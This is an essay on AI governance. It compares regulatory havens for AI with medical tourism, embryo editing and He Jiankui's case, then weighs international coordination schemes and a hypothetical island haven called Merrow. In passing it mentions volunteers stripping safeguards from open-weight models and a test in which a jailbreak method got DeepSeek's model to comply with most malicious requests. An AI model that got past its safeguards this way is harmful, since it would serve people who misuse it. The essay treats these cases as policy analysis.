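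Its strongest protection is an arbitration claim against Honduras under a trade agreement with the United States. For years the claim stood at about $10.8 billion, more than a quarter of Honduras's annual output. The companies now seek $1.6 billion, according to Mealey's *Honduras' Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026). In March 2026 the tribunal refused to hear Honduras's objections to its jurisdiction separately, so the case will go on to the merits. That month Honduras also rejoined the arbitration convention it had left in 2024 (IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026)). A country that stops being a haven can therefore face large claims, and a future Argentine government that withdrew Milei's offer to AI companies might face similar ones.

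Customers may soon no longer need to leave the United States. Montana now lets companies sell experimental drugs to people who consent and whose applications pass a review by a board of doctors and scientists, according to a news summary from the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), an advocacy group critical of human genetic modification. Critics of the law object to the lack of FDA oversight.

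### Start-ups that want to edit embryos

Editing an embryo's genes can change every cell of the future child, who can pass the changes on. The budget provision that stopped Zhang's trial also stops embryo-editing trials in the United States. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes several start-ups that have taken an interest in the technique anyway.

| Company | Reported plans abroad | Position in 2026 |
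|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap Bio | Trials in Honduras | Says it wants to make genetic technology as common as eyeglasses |
| Preventive | Experiments, possibly in the United Arab Emirates | Still working towards embryo editing in May |
| Manhattan Genomics | None reported | Closed in March after a dispute between its founders |
| Origin Genomics | None; says it will operate only in the United States | Launched in March by a founder of Manhattan Genomics |

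The evidence that any of the embryo-editing startups will go abroad is thin. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that Bootstrap Bio might begin trials with edited embryos in Honduras in 2026 or 2027 (cited in Center for Genetics and Society, *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*). But when the company's co-founder discussed Próspera on a podcast, he was talking about gene editing in adults. The claim that Preventive is interested in the Emirates comes from a Wall Street Journal report, and the company describes its purpose as finding out whether the technology can be safe. Origin's founder, Cathy Tie, has pointed to state "right to try" laws as a way around the federal prohibitions, which would not involve leaving the country (Center for Genetics and Society, *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*).

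Max Berry, a co-founder of another company, Nucleostream, told a 2025 conference in California that with good funding someone could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Three professional societies estimated that the research needed to understand the risks would take much more than a decade. Both estimates could be right, because making an edited baby is easier than finding out whether the edit was safe. The editing tool often changes only some of an embryo's cells, and a doctor can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so even a careful clinic could miss a bad edit before the pregnancy began.

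### He Jiankui and what scientists can enforce

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twins from embryos edited to resist HIV. Because he had stayed in China, the authorities could reach him, his colleagues and the records. In 2019 a court convicted him of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison and found that his team had forged an ethics certificate. China had no specific law against implanting an edited embryo at the time, but added one to its criminal code in 2021.

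Scientists had tried to prevent such an experiment without relying on a law. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that going ahead would be irresponsible until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Several American scientists knew of He's plans, and some advised against them, but none raised the alarm in public. NASW's *Heritable consequences* quotes David Baltimore, who had chaired the summit's organising committee, as calling the affair "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community".

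The profession punished He afterwards. His university dismissed him, and The CRISPR Journal retracted his team's article on the ethics of embryo editing because the team had not disclosed that it was already editing embryos. No journal has published the study of the twins. These penalties can end an academic career, and fear of them probably keeps most researchers within the rules, but they did not stop He from opening a new gene-editing laboratory in Beijing after he left prison in 2022.

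A start-up with private money needs less from the profession. Preventive, whose investors include Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, does not have to publish in a journal to attract funding. But it lists respected scientists as advisers, including a co-inventor of one of the newer editing tools, and their departure would embarrass it. Professional societies have less leverage. ISCT (2025), which represents researchers in cell and gene therapy, called for a ten-year moratorium, and *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) repeated the case for one in August, but a company can ignore both.

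Owners of a technology can restrict how others use it. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, licenses some of the main gene-editing tools and forbids licensees to use them for heritable changes. The institute can enforce this ban through patent law, but the ban is weaker where it holds no patents, and non-profit institutions need no written licence for their internal research. Use restrictions in the licences of open-weight AI models are even harder to enforce.

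### Which of these a released model resembles

A drug company gains little by running a careless trial abroad, because its product still needs approval in a rich market. That requirement is much less of a deterrent to a clinic that sells treatments to travellers, or to a scientist who only wants to perform an experiment once.

Quillback's paid service is the part of its business most like a drug, since the company loses money if Europe shuts it out. But Quillback has a weaker incentive to comply than a drug company does, because a general-purpose model can go on sale in Europe before the AI Office has reviewed it, while a drug can't be sold in America until the FDA approves it.

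Publishing a model's weights most resembles He Jiankui's experiment, because the developer acts once, needs no regulator's approval to finish, and cannot undo the result. But an edited gene spreads only through the child's descendants, while thousands of people can copy a model in a day. A released model also reaches further than Próspera's clinics, because nobody has to fly to Roatán to use it. The clinics' adult customers chose to risk their own health, whereas the victims of a misused model, like the twins in He's experiment, have no say.

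AI researchers could try to discipline careless developers as geneticists did, by refusing to publish their papers, hire their staff or host their files, but they would have fewer chances to intervene beforehand. To create gene-edited babies, He Jiankui needed willing couples, embryologists and a clinic, and any of them could have refused or reported the plan. Someone who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model needs to rent a few chips for a short time and needs almost no help from other people.

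## What coordination between countries could do

A country acting alone can often put pressure on a foreign developer through its customers, chip supply or bank, but it has little leverage over a team that gives its model away. Several writers have proposed that governments act together. Most had the largest developers in mind, so their proposals need to be checked against small companies like Quillback and groups that only publish weights.

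### Which matters need common rules

International agreements cost governments time, money and some freedom to write their own laws. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a report from several research groups in Europe and the United States, offers a way to decide when the cost is worth paying. It gives four reasons for governments to cooperate:

- Harm crosses borders.
- Companies can escape a strict rule by moving.
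- Some governments lack the staff or skills to regulate alone.
- Different countries' products and rules have to work together.

The researchers applied these tests to nine policy areas. They found strong benefits from cooperation in overseeing computing providers, evaluating models, monitoring incidents, managing risk and tracing where online content came from. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the origin of training data, chip distribution and reducing bias. The Centre for Future Generations, which helped produce the report, suggests leaving those four mainly to national governments.

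Incident monitoring is one task that needs more than one country. If criminals in Brazil used Quillback's model to write fraudulent emails, the Brazilian police would probably learn of it first. But only Quillback could fix its paid service, only the hosting site could take down the file, and the next victims might live anywhere. A shared incident register would pass on the warning even if the developer never cooperated, because victims and police could file the reports.

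The lower rating for chip distribution is surprising, since two of the proposals below use access to chips to enforce the rules. The rating may be lower because a few countries can already control the supply without a wider agreement.

Identical rules also have drawbacks. Defenders of competition between jurisdictions object that a mistake is hard to notice when every country makes it. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), which draws lessons from older international bodies, warns that a central AI institution could be slow and brittle, and that strict rules make countries harder to recruit. A compute threshold would go out of date especially fast. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, offers a partial solution. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to adjust the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds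 all of them without a new treaty.

A single rule-making body would also let lobbyists concentrate their efforts in one place. OpenAI or Google could send specialists to every meeting, while Quillback could hardly spare one of its 30 staff, so the rules might suit companies with large compliance departments. But national regulators face lobbying too, and a small country that wants an industry's business may be easier to win over than an international board.

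Poorer states may have little say in rules that others write. The Bennett School, a public policy institute in Cambridge, warns in its *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) that treating AI governance as a choice between two camps could exclude billions of people from the technology's benefits. It argues that different rules can achieve the same goal. To reduce bias, for instance, the EU relies on legal duties, while ASEAN countries in South-East Asia use voluntary standards and notices to users. On this view, governments should agree on what their rules must achieve, and each should choose the form of its own rules. But a voluntary standard works only if companies follow it, and a haven could adopt one without checking whether they do.

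### Certifying countries instead of companies

The most detailed proposal is *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which calls for an International AI Organization. Members would agree on minimum standards, and the organisation would certify countries that had put them into law and could enforce them. Each government would supervise its own developers. Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified ones, and could stop exporting advanced chips to them.

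Coordination could be modeled partly on civil aviation. If a country's aviation authority falls short of international standards, the United States can bar that country's airlines, even those with good safety records. A lax government therefore hurts its own airlines, which gives them a reason to want better supervision.

Sanctions usually suffer from free riding because each country wants the others to bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a member that kept importing from a haven would risk losing its own certificate. They cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, who found in 2022 that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but agreements with a trade component did much better.

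The proposal from Trager and colleagues would cover smaller developers than the American state laws do. As an example, they suggest requiring licences for models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Arcee's Trinity Large would need a licence, and Quillback's model is right at the threshold. Regulators would see the plans before training began and could require security measures against copying the weights, so they could presumably refuse an open release. A team that retrained somebody else's model for a few dollars would still not need a licence. Trager and colleagues expected the threshold to need adjusting as developers learned to do more with less computing.

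Customs officers would find the import ban hard to apply. An aircraft has to land at an airport, where officials can check it, but if a Spanish furniture maker designed its chairs with a model from an uncertified country, the chairs would show no sign of it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. The ban could still work through contracts if large buyers required their suppliers to declare which AI services they use, much as sellers of certified timber pass on a record with each sale. This would affect hosted services with business customers much more than free models that suppliers run on their own computers.

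A government could also shelter a developer by classing its work as military, because the scheme covers only civilian AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it studied. The rules for exempt work are often unpublished, so an outside examiner could not tell whether any exist.

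Powerful countries are another difficulty, since few governments would ban American AI if the United States failed its review. The United States has already won an exemption from the minimum tax. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. That might persuade those countries to join, but it would not make them comply. Trager and colleagues also note that the permanent members of the UN Security Council all have an interest in preventing smaller actors from gaining dangerous abilities, for example through open models. Large states might therefore agree on rules for small publishers more easily than on rules for their own leading companies.

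### Accepting each other's tests

A group of countries could agree on minimum rules and accept one another's test results without creating a new organisation. If Singapore's testers examined Quillback's model, the company could use the result in every member country.

Accepting a shared test would make compliance cheaper, which matters most to small developers. If five countries each required their own €200,000 test, a publisher of weights would pay €1 million, and the €300,000 move described earlier would save it money. If all five accepted one test, the publisher would pay €200,000 and have no financial reason to leave.

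Test results from different laboratories also have to be comparable. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) treats this technical problem as separate from the legal one of making national rules compatible. Governments could formally accept each other's certificates while their laboratories tested the same model for different things.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require developers above a compute threshold to have their models, security and management audited. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Most small developers would fall below the threshold.

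The main objection to countries accepting each other's safety tests is that developers could choose the most lenient country, whose standard would then in effect apply everywhere. Malta's quick crypto licences raised the same fear. The EU's AI sandboxes show how the problem can arise even when all member states have the same law.

The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox where developers can test AI systems, mainly high-risk ones, under supervision before selling them. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) surveyed the preparations in June 2025. Spain already had a sandbox and had accepted 12 of its 44 applicants. Five other countries were building theirs and four had announced firm intentions to do so, but 16 had published no detailed plans. Luxembourg was planning a single contact point for companies, which might have to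 consult several regulators elsewhere.

Regulators cannot fine a company under the EU AI Act for what happens in a regulatory sandbox if it follows its agreed plan and their guidance in good faith. When the company leaves the sandbox, it gets a report that authorities must take into account favourably when they assess its product. Under the Act, participation should have the same legal effect throughout the EU, so a start-up could look for the friendliest regulator and use the report everywhere, which Ahern calls "sandbox arbitrage".

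Ahern predicts this behaviour but gives no example of a company that has done it. The benefit to a company is also limited, because it must still obey other laws, such as those on data protection, and the report does not certify that its product complies. Ahern acknowledges that competition between sandboxes may be healthy if companies choose the most efficient one.

The EU has responded with more central control. The Commission has drafted common sandbox rules to avoid fragmentation, according to the law firm CMS, and the AI Office will run an EU-level sandbox from 2028. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that start-ups and other small companies will get priority access to it. Governments have until 2 August 2027, a year longer than before, to open their national sandboxes, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement from the EEAS, the EU's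 diplomatic service.

An international group would have no Commission to write such rules, but its members could inspect each other's testers and stop accepting results from any that did poor work. They might hesitate to reject an ally's tester.

### One lead supervisor

Each of Quillback's regulators sees only part of the company. Under a lead-supervisor system, one authority would collect information on the whole company, and the others would send it what they knew and rely on its findings. Bank supervisors adopted this approach after the BCCI scandal.

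Governments would first have to agree on which country leads in regulating each developer. The place of registration is a poor test because a company can easily change it, and headquarters can be hard to identify, as it is for Quillback. A better test might be where most of the staff who train the models work, with a fallback for companies whose staff are spread across countries.

Europe's data protection law has a similar arrangement for companies with an establishment in the EU. Each company deals mainly with the regulator in the country of its main establishment, which for many American technology firms is Ireland. Other regulators and members of the European Parliament have complained that the Irish regulator moved too slowly. Companies with no EU establishment get no lead regulator, which is why Clearview faced separate cases in several countries.

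The AI Act already makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending this supervision to AI systems that a company builds on its own model, which would put Quillback's model and its chatbot under one authority. The final Omnibus law clarified the office's responsibilities, and CADE reports that it also gave the office powers to inspect premises and accept binding commitments. But the office supervises only the EU side of a developer's business and has no right to obtain records in Singapore.

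A home government may regulate a company leniently because it values the company, or may not want to spend staff time on one with 30 employees. A host country could then block Quillback's paid service, as it can refuse a poorly supervised bank, but people there can download an open-weight model without the government's permission.

### Shared duties for hosting sites and cloud providers

Countries could also agree on common duties for the companies that store models and rent out chips. Hosting sites would ask for documentation or a test result before listing a model. Cloud providers would check their customers and report large rentals. If the main countries imposed the same duties, careful providers would lose less business to lax competitors abroad.

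Of the five tools, only rules for hosting sites act directly on an open release. They do not depend on where the developer is, because the site applies them to the file. For cloud providers, Trager and colleagues want data centres to refuse unlicensed developers and report the training of frontier models.

Hosting sites could not test every model. If one reviewer could check the paperwork of 20 models a day for 250 days a year, checking all three million on Hugging Face would take 600 people a year. Spending a week on each of the 1,000 most downloaded models would take about 20 people. A workable rule would therefore rely on automatic checks for most models and reserve real testing for the popular ones, though the automatic checks could miss a dangerous model with few downloads.

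The duty would also require private companies to judge other people's research, and a cautious site might delete a student's harmless project to avoid trouble. European law on online platforms already requires hosts to explain a removal, and larger platforms must let the user complain. Governments could copy both safeguards and limit the duty to a short list of serious dangers. People would still share files directly. If China stayed out, ModelScope would also remain available, so China's absence would weaken the agreement much more than a small haven's would.

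### Chips as the reward for joining

The certification scheme relies mainly on the threat of lost trade. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adds a reward for joining. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep dangerous systems from non-members. A poorer member might get subsidised access to advanced models, computing capacity, help in adapting models to local needs, or cash. The organisation's own inspectors and other members would check each country's compliance. Members that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced hardware and software.

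*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly proposes denying advanced chips to countries without a certified system for regulating frontier AI. Both proposals would give a haven a reason to change its law. The promise of shared benefits would also partly address the complaint that rich countries write rules that burden poor ones.

O'Keefe would apply the international rules only to models with dangerous abilities and leave the rest to national policy. In principle, this would cover a model retrained with so little compute that a compute threshold misses it. But governments would find developers by monitoring the biggest users of cloud computing, so they would not notice a small team and nobody would test its model.

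Rewards can also backfire. O'Keefe warns that a country could collect chips or model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Members could reduce this risk by offering services they can switch off, such as hosted access. These services are less valuable to a country that can download a strong open-weight model free of conditions. They would lose more value if China became able to supply advanced chips to anyone, which O'Keefe recognises might happen. For now, a country still needs many good chips to serve a large population, whichever model it uses.

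The United States already has much of what this proposal requires, but a country can satisfy the U.S. chip rule of November 2026 without having any AI safety law.

### Where the talks stand in late 2026

The existing network of safety institutes comes closest to the second proposal. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, founded it in November 2024. That year the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before release. In December 2025 the network changed its name to refer to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. It shares testing methods but cannot give developers orders.

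These institutes can examine open-weight models without the developer's permission, because anyone can download them. The network's first joint exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1. In September 2025 the American institute published tests of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. Publishing such results can warn buyers and hosts, but it does not oblige the developer to change anything.

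In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The statement concerns the possibility that AI systems will soon do much of the research at the leading companies, and it doesn't mention small developers or open weights.

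Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) reports that leaders of OpenAI and other companies also made commitments. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation. Frontier labs would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and host evaluators on site. The government could block risky training, and a lab might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These duties are for frontier labs, so a company of Quillback's size would probably have none.

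Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The administration was already wary of international bodies. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The US voluntary testing framework covers only the most capable models.

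China has been more welcoming to international institutions. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, that would emphasize sharing the technology with developing countries. This fits China's support for open models, and its October 2026 export proposal would give open releases an automatic licence. A Chinese-led body might therefore attract the poorer countries that O'Keefe wants to reward, without asking their developers to restrict published weights.

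### A haven that refuses

Merrow is an imaginary island state that has no AI safety rules and has refused to join any of these agreements. The United States, the EU, Japan and most other large markets have joined all of them, but China has not. Two groups work in Merrow. One has 20 staff and sells access to a chatbot with few safeguards, which takes in €4 million a year, three-quarters of it from member countries. The other is six volunteers who download a strong open-weight model, remove its safeguards and publish the result.

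| Tool | Effect on the chatbot company | Effect on the volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying countries | Members ban its product because Merrow has no certificate | Businesses in member countries may avoid the model; private users can still download it |
| Accepting each other's tests | It can pass a test in one member country and sell in all of them, unless the country ban also applies | None, since they sell nothing and want no certificate |
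| Lead supervisor | A member country can take the role and demand records as a condition of sale | A supervisor has no office, customers or income to act on |
| Duties for hosts and clouds | Cloud providers and app stores can refuse to carry it | The main hosting sites refuse the files; direct sharing and ModelScope remain |
| Chips as a reward | Merrow cannot import advanced chips, so the company must rent from suppliers that check customers | They need too few chips for anyone to notice |

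The chatbot company sells €3 million a year in member countries. If it keeps 70 cents of each euro, as in the Berlin example, it earns €2.1 million a year there, or €6.3 million over three years. It would almost certainly spend the €500,000 needed to move to a member country (€300,000) and pass the test (€200,000). A careful company in Merrow would also have to move, because the certification scheme penalises the whole country regardless of how individual companies behave.

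Merrow's government would face a similar calculation. It might collect €2 million a year in fees from AI companies, while the country exports €300 million of goods and services to member countries. If 5% of those exports relied on local AI, the ban would put €15 million of trade at risk. Exporters would soon ask the government to join.

The volunteers pay Merrow almost nothing, so it has no financial reason to defend them, but it may not bother to stop them either. Other countries could make publishing such a model a crime, but extradition treaties usually require the act to be a crime in both places, so Merrow would not have to hand over volunteers who stayed there.

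The other tools could do little once copies of the model were circulating, because those copies would still work even if Merrow joined the group the next day and closed the team down.

Member countries would have had more influence over the company that made the original model. If that company was based in a member country or sold its services there, a regulator could have required it, before publishing the weights, to measure how easily outsiders could remove the safeguards. The company would usually be much larger than the volunteers' team and have money and staff that regulators could reach. If a Chinese developer with no business in the member countries had published the original, those countries would have needed China's agreement to impose even that check.
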